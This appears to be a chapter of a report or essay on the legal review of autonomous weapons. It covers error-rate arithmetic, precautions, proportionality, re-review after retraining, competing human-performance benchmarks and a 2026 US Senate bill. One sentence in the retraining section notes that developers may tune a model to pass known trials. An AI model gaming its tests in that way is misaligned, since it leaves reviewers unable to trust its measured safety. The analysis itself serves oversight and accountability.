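Manufacturers often describe recognition software by its accuracy, the share of all objects that it classifies correctly. A weapon can have high accuracy even when a large share of its attacks would be wrong. Suppose an area contains 1,000 objects, of which 20 are lawful targets. The weapon finds 19 of the 20 and wrongly selects 1 per cent of the other 980, or about ten. It has classified about 989 of the 1,000 objects correctly, so its manufacturer can truthfully call it 99 per cent accurate. Yet about ten of its 29 attacks, roughly a third, are on objects that it may not lawfully attack.

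The share of wrong attacks is so high because the weapon encounters 49 protected objects for every lawful target, and at that ratio even a low error rate produces many errors. If *p* is the share of objects that are lawful targets, *s* the share of lawful targets that the weapon finds, and *f* the share of protected objects that it wrongly selects, then the share of its attacks that are wrong is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*]. The table applies this formula to the same weapon in four areas, with *s* at 95 per cent and *f* at 1 per cent in each.

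| Lawful targets per 1,000 objects | Lawful targets attacked | Protected objects attacked | Accuracy | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 5 | 97.0% | 1% |
| 200 | 190 | 8 | 98.2% | 4% |
| 20 | 19 | 9.8 | 98.9% | 34% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 10 | 99.0% | 84% |

The weapon's accuracy rises slightly from the top row to the bottom, while its attacks go from almost all lawful to mostly unlawful. A weapon that never attacked anything would be 99.8 per cent accurate in the last area.

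A specification should therefore limit *f* directly, and the approved conditions of use should state how common lawful targets have to be. For 95 per cent of its attacks to be against lawful targets in the area with 20 of them, the weapon could wrongly select no more than about one protected object in 1,000. For 99 per cent, the limit would be about one in 5,000. The same weapon may perform acceptably against an armoured column in the desert and be unusable a week later, when the surviving tanks have scattered among farm vehicles.

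An attack on the wrong target may be an honest mistake rather than a crime if the attacker reasonably believed that the target was military. But a commander who knows from the test report that a third of the attacks will be wrong can hardly claim to believe that each target is lawful.

### Precautions as duties to break off, wait or ask

Precautions are easier to turn into requirements, because many of them call for a specific action when a certain event occurs. A drone that hunts rocket launchers could be required to break off within two seconds if a person appears within 50 metres of the target before the drone's final dive. It could be required to circle while a bus drives past. If it cannot identify an object with confidence, it could be required to send a picture to an operator and request guidance. Each requirement specifies a trigger and a response, and can include a time limit, so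 testers can stage the trigger and count how often the weapon responds correctly.

The weapon can meet such requirements only if it can sense the target's surroundings as well as the target. A mine that can distinguish an army truck from a civilian car may still explode under the truck while the car is driving alongside, hitting the right target but without any precaution to protect the car. Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down rockets, does take the surroundings into account. According to Buchan, it predicts whether a rocket will hit a populated area and determines when it can intercept the rocket safely, given where the debris will fall.

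The requirement to ask depends on how much certainty an attack requires. Suppose an army translates the legal idea of a reasonable belief into a confidence score of at least 90 out of 100. If measurement errors in clear weather can shift the score by 3 points, the weapon should attack only at 93 or above. If fog increases the possible error to 12 points, even a perfect score would not be enough, and the weapon should not attack by itself. Testers also have to check that the scores are accurate, because software can give a high score to the wrong object. Roughly nine in ten of the objects that score about 90 should be lawful targets, and the table above shows why this may stop being true when lawful targets become rarer.

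A weapon without a supervisor has to break off in every case it would otherwise have referred to one. This makes unsupervised weapons less useful in confusing surroundings, and armies will feel some pressure to lower the threshold. Testers should therefore record how often the weapon breaks off needlessly, so that the army knows how much the requirement limits the weapon before anyone is tempted to relax it in battle.

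Some precautions remain with the human commander, such as choosing a smaller warhead, attacking at night when a factory is empty, or warning the residents. Reviewers can require the commander to consider these steps, but they cannot test whether the weapon takes them.

### Whether proportionality can be specified in advance

Proportionality is harder to reduce to a number. It compares expected harm to civilians with expected military advantage, which have no common unit. Engineers can estimate how many people a blast would kill at a given distance, but they cannot calculate how many deaths destroying a bridge would justify, because that depends on the course of the battle. On Monday, enemy tanks may be about to cross the bridge and cut off a brigade. By Wednesday, the front may have moved on, leaving the bridge with little military value. The attack might then be lawful on Monday and unlawful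 on Wednesday, even though the bridge looks the same and the same families live beside it. A limit fixed at the factory, such as "no more than two civilian deaths per bridge", would be too strict on Monday and too lax on Wednesday.

Training software on commanders' past decisions would not solve this. Testers would need to know the right answers to mark the software's, and experienced commanders disagree about hard cases. A test could show that the software's answers usually match those of a panel of officers, which is some evidence of sound judgement. But the panel would be judging written scenarios, and the software would still need information about the state of the battle that its sensors cannot detect.

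Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that the commander can make this judgement before launch, so the software does not have to, if the conditions of use are narrow enough. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy rocket launchers in four square kilometres of uninhabited valley during the next hour. The commander knows the military value of destroying the launchers at that time and, from surveillance, that no civilians are there. The engineers then have to show only that the drone stays within the area and time limit, attacks nothing except launchers and causes no more damage than expected, all of which can be written into a specification.

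Now suppose that, 20 minutes after launch, a group of refugees stops to rest beside a launcher. The commander assessed the attack on the basis that the valley had no civilians in it, which is no longer true. The law requires people to cancel an attack when it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive, but if nobody is watching, nobody will notice the refugees and cancel it. An artillery crew can't recall a shell either, but a shell lands within a minute or two, which leaves little time for the scene to change, whereas the drone may search for an hour.

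If civilians have a 0.2 per cent chance of arriving near the launcher in any given minute and then stay there, the chance that they are present is about 2 per cent after ten minutes and 11 per cent after an hour. A commander who knows this cannot treat the expected harm as zero, and should include the risk in the original judgement or shorten the attack. If the drone also breaks off whenever it detects people near the target, but fails to detect one group in ten, the risk of an attack on the civilians after an hour falls from 11 per cent to about 1 per cent.

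Such a rule is stricter than the law, which would permit some harm to civilians if the target were valuable enough. An enemy who learned of the rule could protect launchers by parking them next to people. The rule also doesn't account for changes in military advantage. If the launcher's crew abandon it, or the two sides agree a ceasefire, the attack may no longer be justified, even though nothing has changed in the drone's camera image.

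The reply therefore works for short attacks in places where civilians rarely appear, provided that trials have shown how reliably the weapon breaks off an attack. It fails for a road or a town, where a commander cannot know who will be near the target in half an hour. Drawing the line between these cases is a legal question as well as a technical one. Boulanin and colleagues list as an open question how long before an attack, and how far from it, people may make the evaluations that the law requires.

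Reviewers can still help commanders with the judgement. Buchan discusses Where's Daddy?, a system that Israel has used in Gaza to track people to their homes so that its forces can attack them there. People make the final decision, so it is not an autonomous weapon, but its normal use puts families and neighbours at risk. Buchan concludes that reviewers must warn commanders about this risk, require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack, and tell commanders to consider waiting or using a smaller munition.

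### What lawyers need from engineers

Lawyers and engineers can easily misunderstand each other over words such as "reliable". A shell that explodes 95 per cent of the time may count as reliable, but a recognition system that is right about 95 per cent of the objects it selects directs one attack in 20 at the wrong target. A lawyer who reads "95 per cent reliable" in a test report has to ask what the weapon did in the other 5 per cent of cases.

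For each requirement, the lawyer needs to know how often the weapon failed, in how many trials and under which conditions, and how uncertain the result is. The lawyer also needs a list of what nobody tested. Many armies cannot afford all the trials they want. If they run fewer, the results may be too uncertain to support approval for use in towns but still support approval for use on the open sea. An army that saves money this way should limit the weapon's use to the settings its results support.

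Buchan lists several reasons why good test results may not satisfy a reviewer when a weapon relies on AI. Its developers may be unable to explain why it acts as it does, and without a technical explanation, a good record of telling civilians from combatants may be "more luck than judgement". The developers may have trained it on incomplete or biased data, or it may keep learning and change after the tests. An enemy could also tamper with the software, or alter the look of a school bus so that the weapon classifies it as a military transport.

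This last point is partly right. If a weapon makes no errors in thousands of varied trials, its success in those conditions is almost certainly not luck. But an explanation matters when someone wants to use the weapon in other conditions. If engineers can show that it recognises tanks by their shape, a lawyer may accept a move from desert to grassland, but if it may be relying on the colour of the sand, the desert results are weak evidence of how it will perform on grassland.

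When engineers cannot settle such doubts, reviewers can restrict the weapon. Sanders and Copeland (2020) argue in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that reviews should restrict use wherever a weapon cannot predictably and reliably comply with the law. Buchan describes an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes civilians from combatants well when it drives slowly over firm ground in good weather, but much less well at speed on rough ground in bad weather. Reviewers can give commanders a checklist that confines the vehicle to the first set of conditions. They can also limit a weapon to defensive use or require direct human control at all times, and if no restriction is enough, the weapon stays out of service.

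Lawyers can also help engineers, most usefully early on. In *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Boutin (2021) calls for "compliance by design", in which developers treat legal duties as system requirements from the start.

Secrecy and cost make legal reviews harder. The lawyer may lack clearance for the test data, or the manufacturer may refuse to reveal how its software works, a particular problem for states that buy weapons abroad. Agreed requirements help a little, because a cleared test team can report whether the weapon met each one without disclosing how. SIPRI (2015) found that testing autonomous features takes so much money and expertise that states have a strong reason to cooperate and share information on reviews.

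### When a change calls for a new review

Article 36 covers "new" weapons, and under Buchan's test a material change makes an existing weapon new. Altering software that defends a state's own networks so that it can pursue intruders into the attackers' networks calls for a new review, but making a drone lighter to save fuel does not. A state must also review a weapon again if the state's legal obligations change, for instance because it joins a new treaty. British policy, as written, is stricter and calls for further review after any change in a system's use or capability.

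Retraining is the difficult case, because nobody can tell from the change itself whether it is material. Suppose an army retrains its drone on recent pictures of enemy tanks. The share of tanks it finds rises from 90 to 95 per cent, and its average error rate on civilian vehicles falls. A reviewer who saw only these averages would call the change an improvement, but the drone now wrongly selects eight ambulances in 1,000, up from one.

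After every retraining, testers can run the whole set of trials again and check the weapon against the separate limits for each class. If it still meets every limit and its approved conditions of use have not changed, the earlier legal review can stand. If it misses a limit, or the army wants to use it somewhere new, lawyers have to review it again. Testers should also replace some of the trials each time, or developers will gradually tune the model to pass the ones they know.

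States and scholars disagree about whether reviews should continue throughout a weapon's life. Australia has chosen to continue them. Copeland divides the process into an early stage that informs designers of the law, a decision before the weapon's first use in war, and monitoring while it is in service. Buchan argues that Article 36 requires a new review only after a material change. For a weapon whose software stays fixed between updates, the two views may lead to similar practice, because noticing a material change requires monitoring. The campaign group Article 36, named after the provision, suggests that new evidence of harm should also trigger a review, which would catch faults present from the start.

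The disagreement matters more for a weapon that keeps learning in the field. Two drones that leave the factory identical may behave differently after a month in different places, and neither will be quite the weapon that the reviewers cleared. Occasional field reviews might be enough if a drone learns only how to save battery power, but if it learns what counts as a target, it could start making unlawful attacks between reviews. An army can avoid the problem by switching off learning in the field and releasing tested updates instead.

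That solution requires fast testing, and testing time became a subject of dispute in 2026. In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) observe that testing a model for review can take longer than developing the next version. If tests take six weeks and a new version appears every two, the army is always using software three versions old. Some US politicians want to cut procurement rules, and the White House has ordered a revision of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Wood and Hamilton think neither step would remove the underlying difficulty of testing systems that learn from data.

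They propose instead that the United States and other NATO countries place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, where developers could choose to consult them. Review would then take place during development. When it starts only at the end, a single defect may force the company to rework every version built on it. For example, an adviser who learns in the second month that nobody has collected pictures of ambulances could save the company a year of work.

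But the proposal lets companies choose whether to ask for advice, and those that most need it may be the least likely to ask. Advisers who helped write a requirement may also find it hard to admit later that it was wrong, so someone else should make the final legal decision. Advisers also wouldn't make the trials shorter. An army in a hurry could save more time by automating the trials it repeats after each update, and by approving the first version for a narrow set of conditions that it can test quickly.

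## What standard of performance relative to humans is demanded

An official who sets a limit on how many ambulances a drone may wrongly select in 10,000 encounters needs a reason for choosing that limit. Soldiers also attack wrong targets, so many writers use their record as the benchmark. They disagree about which soldiers to use, whether the weapon must match or outperform them, and whether the comparison can justify approval at all.

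### Six possible standards

People who ask whether a weapon is good enough may have any of six standards in mind:

- Average soldier: the weapon breaks the law of war no more often than the average soldier would in the same situation.
- Well-trained soldier: it breaks the law no more often than a well-trained soldier who acts reasonably would in the same situation.
- Supervised alternative: it does better than the best available weapon that works under human supervision.
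- The law itself: it meets the requirements of the law of war in its approved conditions of use, however well or badly people perform.
- Near-zero error: it almost never attacks a wrong target.
- No sufficient level: no performance, however good, would justify letting it decide to attack.

Suppose that average gunners wrongly attack 50 of every 10,000 civilian vehicles they meet on a certain road, well-trained gunners 20, and the best supervised drone 12. An unsupervised drone that wrongly attacks 30 is better than the average gunner but worse than the other two. If engineers reduce its figure to 10, it beats all three but still falls far short of a no-error standard. These error rates alone don't determine whether using the drone would be lawful, which also depends on how many of the vehicles on the road are military and on what else the commander could have done to spare the civilian ones.

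An autonomous weapon's error rate should be compared with the human baseline, the measured error rate of people doing the same task under the same conditions. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles they meet in a town and 0.1 per cent of those they meet in the desert, and that four in five of their encounters happen in the town. Their overall error rate is 0.82 per cent. A drone that works only in the desert and wrongly attacks 0.4 per cent of civilian vehicles has about half the soldiers' overall error rate, but four times their error rate in the desert.

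### Arkin's case for weapons that outperform soldiers

Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), made the best-known argument for comparing weapons with soldiers. Arkin is a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and the argument has five steps:

1. Wars will continue, and armies will eventually fight them with autonomous robots.
2. Soldiers break the law of war, and training has not stopped them.
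3. Many of the causes, such as fear and revenge, need not exist in a machine.
4. Machines can therefore come to obey the law better than soldiers do in comparable circumstances, though not perfectly.
5. Better obedience would mean fewer dead civilians, so the goal is worth pursuing.

The evidence for the second step includes a 2006 US Army survey in which about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating noncombatants, which included hitting them or needlessly damaging property. The survey shows that misconduct was common, but not how often soldiers shot the wrong person, which is the error rate that a weapon's recognition software would have to improve on.

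For the third step, Arkin argues that a robot has no life to protect, so it can move closer to a figure in a doorway and hold its fire until the figure is clearly identified, when a frightened soldier may shoot. A robot also need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information into what they already believe. Arkin cites this as a likely factor when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots might also combine data from more sensors than a person could, and report violations by the soldiers around them.

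The fourth step does not follow from the third alone. A machine without human faults may have others, and Arkin's conclusion holds only if these do less harm. Arkin concedes that recognising legitimate targets remained a daunting problem. Some of the benefits also do not require autonomy, since the pilot of a remotely controlled drone is in no danger either and so has no need to shoot first. Arkin answers that abuses occur even with an operator directly in charge, and that killing from a distance can numb people to what they are doing.

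In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin says that before anyone uses an autonomous weapon, it must obey the law of war better than humans do, without performing its mission less well. Arkin expects this to be possible only in narrow, highly specific situations, with the weapons working alongside soldiers, and "not soon and not easily". Arkin also says that no one involved, from scientists to commanders, may develop or use such weapons until the weapons can show adequate distinction and proportionality. A weapon must therefore meet the legal standard as well as outperform soldiers. If a weapon did both, Arkin thinks there might even be a moral duty to use it, but supports a moratorium until then.

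### Lucas and the "Arkin test"

George Lucas, a philosopher who taught at US Navy institutions, turned this idea into a rule for approval in *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies* (2013) and called it the "Arkin test". He holds that an army may lawfully use an unmanned system once someone has shown that it complies with the law and the rules of engagement "as (or even more) reliably and consistently as human agents under similar circumstances".

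Under Lucas's "Arkin test", a weapon may be used if it performs as well as soldiers, which is a lower standard than Arkin's own goal of weapons that outperform them. Lucas compares the test to the Turing test, which a machine passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's.

Lucas derives the rule from three others: a lawful mission does not become unlawful because a machine carries it out; an army owes it to its own troops to reduce their risk as much as it can; and it must use whichever available means is likely to comply most closely with the law. Lucas concludes that an army may use a machine that performs as well as soldiers, and must use one that both lowers the risk to its troops and improves compliance.

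A weapon that performs as well as human soldiers may still break the law, because the soldiers may be breaking it too. Suppose the soldiers at a checkpoint carelessly fire on three of every 1,000 civilian cars because their officers tolerate it. A machine that also fires on three would pass a test that requires equal performance, but it would be repeating their violations. Matching the soldiers shows that the machine complies with the law if the soldiers comply themselves, so someone has to check that before measuring them.

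Lucas places most of the responsibility on those who build and buy the weapon. Before testing, they must determine numerical benchmarks for human performance in the expected conditions of use, and procurement officials must write these into the contract. Manufacturers must then meet or exceed the benchmarks. Anyone who skips the tests or falsifies the results could face prosecution for war crimes. Fixing the benchmarks first is a useful safeguard, because a company that had already seen its weapon's results could look for a group of soldiers who did worse.

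Lucas also forbids armies to delegate the decision to attack solely to a machine "in the absence of human oversight". Passing the Arkin test is therefore not enough to qualify a weapon for unsupervised use. Lucas does not define oversight, so a government might argue that planning before launch counts as oversight, but the test alone does not support that argument.

### Corn's demand for greater confidence than in a soldier

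The law professor Geoffrey Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, begins by observing that soldiers are themselves autonomous. They make their own judgements in battle, and no training can guarantee that their decisions will be lawful. Armies may still send them to fight because training, discipline and responsible command give enough confidence that they will obey the law.

Commanders keep shaping soldiers after they join a unit by drilling them, correcting them and showing them what the unit will not tolerate, but none of this affects a weapon's software. Corn likens the weapon to a recruit who goes into battle straight from basic training, except that even a recruit soon learns how the unit behaves. The army must therefore have whatever confidence it needs in the weapon before fielding it.

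Corn concludes that reviewers should demand more confidence in the weapon's legal compliance than in a soldier's, for two reasons. The commander can do little to correct the weapon later, and experts can examine and debug software, whereas a soldier's dangerous flaws may stay hidden until they cause a crime. The second reason was optimistic, since nobody can read the rules of a trained model as they would ordinary code. But it still partly holds, because testers can run copies of the same model through thousands of scenes, which they could never do with a soldier.

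In discussing close combat, Corn also writes that there is no reason to demand more from the weapon than from a human soldier. The two statements are compatible because confidence is different from performance. An army might believe that a new soldier will wrongly fire on between one and ten of every 1,000 civilian cars, and accept that uncertainty because a sergeant will notice a bad shot. For a weapon that nobody will correct, it might accept five, the middle of that range, but want trials to show that the true figure is almost certainly no higher.

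Governments have the duty to set such standards. Corn wants officials who approve a weapon on inadequate evidence to bear criminal responsibility for any resulting violations of the law that they could have foreseen. Corn calls this "procurement responsibility".

Corn rejects a standard of zero risk, since no soldier could meet it. A demand for near-zero error could also do harm if it kept out of service a weapon that makes two mistakes where soldiers make 20. Still, the setting can sometimes bring the risk to civilians close to zero. Corn contrasts the Phalanx gun with the anti-personnel landmine. Neither can tell a civilian from an enemy, but anyone may step on a mine, while almost nothing except a real threat sets off the gun at sea. Near-zero error is a reasonable condition of approval for such a gun, and it would burden the navy little.

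### Which human is the yardstick

An army could make almost any autonomous weapon look good by choosing which humans to compare it with. Exhausted conscripts at a checkpoint at night are easier to outperform than rested officers with an hour to study a video feed. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council that human conduct in war is "not always a very high standard".

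Equipment can also distort the comparison. A drone with an infrared camera may beat a soldier with binoculars but lose to the same soldier watching the infrared picture. The improvement then comes from the camera, and the army could get that improvement without letting the drone choose targets.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that the weapon should be measured against the people who would do the job if the army rejected it, equipped as well as the army could equip them. This is a good rule, but the job has to be identified correctly. Corn notes that soldiers in close combat make quick judgements, mostly about who is an enemy, while a headquarters planning an attack can weigh the harm to civilians against the military gain. A drone that replaces a planned air strike should therefore have to match the headquarters, since comparing it with an infantryman under fire would leave most of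 the headquarters' work untested.

Performance is harder to measure against a reasonable soldier than against an average one. The legal standard for a reasonable commander stays the same even if a whole army becomes careless and its average performance falls. Testers can't select reasonable commanders for a trial without deciding what counts as reasonable, so they would first need a panel to agree on the right answers. This is feasible for telling tanks from tractors but much harder for judging proportionality.

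### What a lower average can hide

A weapon may make fewer errors than soldiers and still be more dangerous to some people. Human Rights Watch warns that developers' biases, including in their choice of training data, could lead to discrimination by sex, race or ability. Suppose soldiers wrongly fire on 40 of 10,000 civilians, at the same rate for everyone. A weapon wrongly fires on 20, but 15 of these are among the 1,000 civilians who walk with a stick, because it mistakes the sticks for rifles. The weapon halves the total number of errors but raises the risk for people with sticks from 4 in 1,000 to 15 in 1,000.

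Testers can look for bias in the weapon by comparing it with soldiers separately for each group of people. Soldiers may be biased too, since Arkin lists dehumanising the enemy among the causes of war crimes. But testers can only examine the groups they think of. If the weapon proves safer than soldiers for nearly everyone but worse for a few, an official will still have to decide whether that is acceptable.

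Average error rates also don't show how errors cluster. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* lists "operational failures cascading at machine speed" among the military objections to these weapons, and rightly treats this as a separate danger from a high error rate. Suppose each of 100 soldiers has a 1 per cent chance of making a certain mistake on any day, independently of the others. On average, one soldier a day makes it, and more than five make it on the same day only about once in 2,000 days. Suppose instead that 100 identical weapons mistake a new type of relief truck for a rocket launcher, and that a convoy of these trucks passes all of them on one day in 100. The average is still one wrong attack a day, but all 100 happen on the same day.

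Weapons running the same software can all make the same mistake, but soldiers' mistakes are not independent either, because one false intelligence report can mislead a whole battalion. Engineers can also correct every copy of a program overnight, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers in groups. But engineers can start only once someone notices the error, and if nobody is supervising, that may be after the weapons have destroyed a convoy. An official comparing the weapon with soldiers should therefore compare their worst performance as well as their average, and limit how many weapons run a new version of the software at once.

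Soldiers and autonomous weapons also violate the law for different reasons. Arkin lists revenge, frustration, poor training and pressure to produce a high body count among the causes of soldiers' violations. A weapon free of these problems can still misidentify targets, and it may attack a tractor because of a shadow that no gunner would have noticed. A soldier can also refuse an unlawful order, whereas a weapon will attack whatever fits its target profile, even if the person who launched it intends a crime. Heyns quotes the observation that robots do not question their commanders, and adds that governments could use such weapons against their own people.

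For civilian deaths, only the total should count, provided that it includes every cause. Simulator trials can leave some causes out. Soldiers will probably behave better in a simulator than in war, because none of them has just lost a friend. The weapon may also do better there, because the scenes contain few things that its developers did not expect. Trials use lawful orders, so they don't test the protection that soldiers provide by refusing unlawful ones. An army that gives up this protection has to replace it, for example by requiring two officers to authorise each launch.

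### The law sets duties for each attack

Even a fair comparison with soldiers does not settle whether using an autonomous weapon is lawful. The law governs each attack, so a commander cannot justify an unlawful attack on one bus by pointing out that the army's new weapons have spared five others. The rules also do not loosen when soldiers behave badly. *Out of the loop* accordingly holds that the question for lawyers is whether autonomous weapons comply with the norms that states have set. Heyns concludes that using a weapon is unlawful wherever it cannot reliably tell combatants from civilians. On this view, its use would be unlawful even if soldiers in the same place could not reliably tell them apart either.

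Those who favour the comparison reply that the law requires commanders to take feasible precautions, not to be perfect, and that an attack on the wrong target may be an honest mistake. The law also requires attackers to choose means that keep civilian harm low, which is itself a comparison. Heyns reports the argument that if machines could be made to comply better than people, states might be obliged to use them.

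An autonomous weapon must meet the legal requirements before anyone compares its performance with that of soldiers. If it meets them, the comparison helps the commander choose between lawful means. An army that relied on the comparison alone could approve an unlawful weapon because its soldiers' conduct was slightly worse.

The legal standard can be lower than human performance. A weapon that recognises civilians far less well than a soldier does can still be lawful where there are no civilians. Artillery shells cannot recognise anything, but armies use them lawfully by choosing where and when to fire. Requiring every autonomous weapon to match a soldier's judgement would rule out some uses that put very few civilians at risk.

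### Whether any performance is enough

In his 2013 report, Heyns says that letting a machine decide whom to kill and when may be wrong in principle, even if autonomous weapons obey the law and save lives on average. If it is wrong, no level of technical competence can justify it.

A comparison with courts shows why many people find this convincing. If software reached the right verdict in criminal trials more often than judges do, many people would still object to a life sentence that no person had considered, because the accused is owed the attention of someone who understands what prison means. Heyns cites courts' reluctance to try people in their absence as an example of the same concern. Someone killed by a weapon loses more than a prisoner does and cannot appeal.

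On this view, a person has to make each decision to kill and bear the weight of the death. This applies to enemy soldiers as well as civilians, so showing that a weapon kills fewer civilians would not meet the requirement. Human Rights Watch argues that machines cannot understand or respect the value of a life, and that their algorithms reduce people to data points. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Heyns cites, argues that the existing law of war implicitly requires a human decision to kill, and he regards every killing without one as arbitrary. Heyns told the Human Rights Council that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*.

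Heyns also fears that weapons built to do no worse than the minimum expected of soldiers could not do better. For example, a sniper who sees an enemy conscript sitting alone and reading a letter may decide not to shoot, even though the law allows it. An error rate cannot measure this mercy, because shooting the conscript would not count as an error.

Critics can point to artillery crews, who kill people they never see. If a crew's decision to shell a position involves enough human judgement, then perhaps a commander's decision to send a drone into a small valley for ten minutes does too. As with proportionality, this reply is persuasive only for short, confined attacks. Heyns extends the demand for human judgement to older weapons, and counts its absence among the reasons for banning landmines.

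A harder objection is that if a weapon would kill ten civilians where soldiers would kill 20, forbidding it to protect human dignity would mean ten more civilian deaths. In many cases, supporters of a ban have a good answer: keep the software and let it advise a person. If an attack goes ahead only when both agree, they should make fewer wrong attacks together than either would alone. But this takes time and a working radio link. A ship's gun that fires at missiles has too little time, though the concern for dignity is weak there because the target is an object. The remaining disagreement is over attacks on people where no operator can stay in contact with the weapon, and more trials will not resolve it.

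Some philosophers, including Dieter Birnbacher, doubt that dignity is the right basis for the argument, as Amanda Sharkey notes in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018). Lucas thinks moral language has mostly confused the debate, and that armies need machines that are safe, reliable and lawful rather than ethical. *Robots and Respect* nonetheless finds the case strong enough to support a ban. Some states have also taken up the argument in the international talks, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018).

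Responsibility is a separate problem that new rules could partly solve. Heyns considers whether programmers, manufacturers, commanders, soldiers or political leaders could be held responsible, but each may have an excuse. A commander, for example, is liable for a subordinate's crime only if he or she knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it, and few commanders will understand the weapon's software. Heyns argues that a weapon should count as unlawful if its nature makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

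Heyns suggests that states could assign responsibility in advance and require weapons to record every lethal attack for later review. Lucas would apply product liability to honest errors and criminal law to recklessness. Corn proposes procurement responsibility for the officials who approve the weapon, but admits that they rarely command anyone, so the present doctrine would have to change. None of these proposals would make someone culpable in every case. The more thoroughly an army has tested a weapon, the harder it is to call a remaining error foreseeable. The victims' families might then receive compensation without anyone being guilty, which can also happen after a soldier's honest mistake.

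Amoroso and Tamburrini give human control three roles: to catch the weapon's failures, to ensure that someone is responsible, and to leave decisions about life and property to a moral agent. On this division, a low error rate in testing can justify replacing a person only in the first role. Cook argues in *Taming Killer Robots* that autonomous weapons are not inherently unlawful, but that states should add a requirement of "meaningful human control". Cook also warns that the phrase is useless, and possibly harmful, until someone says what it means in practice. A government that removes the supervisor because the weapon performs well should therefore say who will be responsible and why it may leave the decision to a machine.

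### The "safer and more reliable" clause

In June 2026 the US senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed a bill that would compare unsupervised weapons with supervised ones. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) would require personnel to monitor autonomous weapons consistently, but would exempt weapons without continuous monitoring under certain conditions. The Secretary of Defense would first have to complete the review set out in the bill and find the weapon "safer and more reliable for the intended use" than continuously supervised alternatives that officials have verified for that use. The Secretary would then have to notify the congressional defence committees of the intended use, and the exemption would apply if no committee objected within 30 days.

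"Verified" here means that officials have reviewed and approved the alternative, which is broader than the engineering sense of checking a system against a specification. The weapon is therefore compared with an approved machine and its operator, not with soldiers using ordinary weapons.

This can make the clause stricter than the Arkin test. Suppose soldiers make wrong attacks in 3 per cent of cases, a supervised drone in 1.2 per cent and an unmonitored drone in 1.5 per cent. The unmonitored drone errs half as often as the soldiers but fails under the clause. The clause can also be laxer. If the only verified alternative is an old model that errs in 1.9 per cent of cases, the unmonitored drone passes, even where well-trained soldiers would err in only 1 per cent. A department that wanted the exemption would have little reason to develop a better supervised weapon.

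The obvious alternative is often the same weapon with a supervisor, and the clause is very demanding in that comparison. A supervisor who can only stop attacks cannot add wrong ones, so removing the supervisor cannot reduce the number of civilians the weapon wrongly attacks. The unsupervised version could be "safer" only in some other way, such as by intercepting missiles that a hesitant supervisor would have let through, or by operating without a radio link that the enemy could trace to the crew.

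The clause does not specify who has to be safer, although elsewhere the bill mentions risks to both the department's personnel and civilians. This matters because a drone that keeps its operators out of range of enemy guns might be safer for them but more dangerous for the people below. "More reliable" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the weapon launches every time or that it rarely picks a wrong target. The clause requires the weapon to be both safer and more reliable, but sets no margin, number of trials or level of certainty.

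The bill also does not make clear which alternatives count. It most naturally means that the weapon must outperform all the verified ones, but it does not say "all" or "the best". If no supervised weapon is approved for the intended use, there is nothing to compare with. A cautious lawyer would then refuse the exemption, while a less cautious one might grant it because there is no alternative to outperform.

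Read literally, the bill would release an exempt weapon from continuous monitoring, routine testing throughout its life, and renewed review after three years, although other Pentagon rules might still require tests. A separate ban on autonomous lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment" would continue to apply, so performance alone would not be enough. The finding that a weapon is safer than its rivals can go out of date, for instance when a better-performing supervised model appears or the enemy changes its decoys, but the exemption does not require the Secretary to repeat the comparison.

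The committees' power to object is a limited check. Any one committee can block the exemption, but it takes effect if none objects within 30 days. A president might also dispute whether an objection is binding, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that a single house of Congress cannot veto executive decisions. Most importantly, the U.S. Senate bill requires the Secretary to tell the committees only how the department intends to use the weapon. To judge whether the weapon is safer, they would also need the test results for both weapons, broken down by the kinds of people and objects each wrongly attacked.

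## How the evidence is gathered, and where it is weak

Suppose an army wants to protect a supply depot from small attack drones. It orders a launcher with a radar, a camera and a rack of interceptors, which fly at a drone and explode beside it. Trained software classifies objects in the sky as attack drones or something else. The army plans to have a person supervise the launcher at first, and later to leave it unsupervised at night.

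The US Army already uses comparable hardware. Its jet-powered Coyote interceptor, which destroys drones with an explosive warhead, has 170 combat kills, according to TWZ's *Army Coyote Drone Hunting Drones Have Scored 170 Combat Kills*. But that count doesn't show how many interceptors missed or whether any hit something other than an enemy drone. An assessment of the imagined launcher needs evidence about both kinds of failure, because a missed drone could kill people in the depot and a wrong shot could bring down an air ambulance.

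### Requirements and training data

The army's planners first write down what the launcher must do and where. "Engage hostile drones" is too loose, because the engineers would have to guess what counts as hostile. A list of 30 enemy models is too narrow, because the launcher would not engage any other model. The Department of Defense illustrates the problem with a robot arm that has to pick up a tool without hitting anything else. A rule against touching objects would also forbid picking up the tool, and a list of objects to avoid would omit any object added to the bench later.

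The planners limit the targets to objects of a certain size and speed that approach the depot below 500 metres, within three kilometres, in winds of up to 40 km/h. Experts can find contradictions in these requirements before anyone builds the system, but they may not notice that the air ambulance that lands in the depot's car park is missing. A supervisor from the area would recognise the helicopter. If the launcher is to work without a supervisor, someone has to ask experienced operators why they held fire each time and add their reasons to the requirements.

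Developers then collect pictures and radar tracks of drones, birds and aircraft, and label each one. An inspector can check the labels and look for gaps. For example, a collection might have 3,000 pictures of microlights, which are very light sport aircraft, but none in drizzle because all were taken on two sunny afternoons at one airfield. Data on enemy drones is harder to get, because enemies hide their plans and equipment and mislead observers about them.

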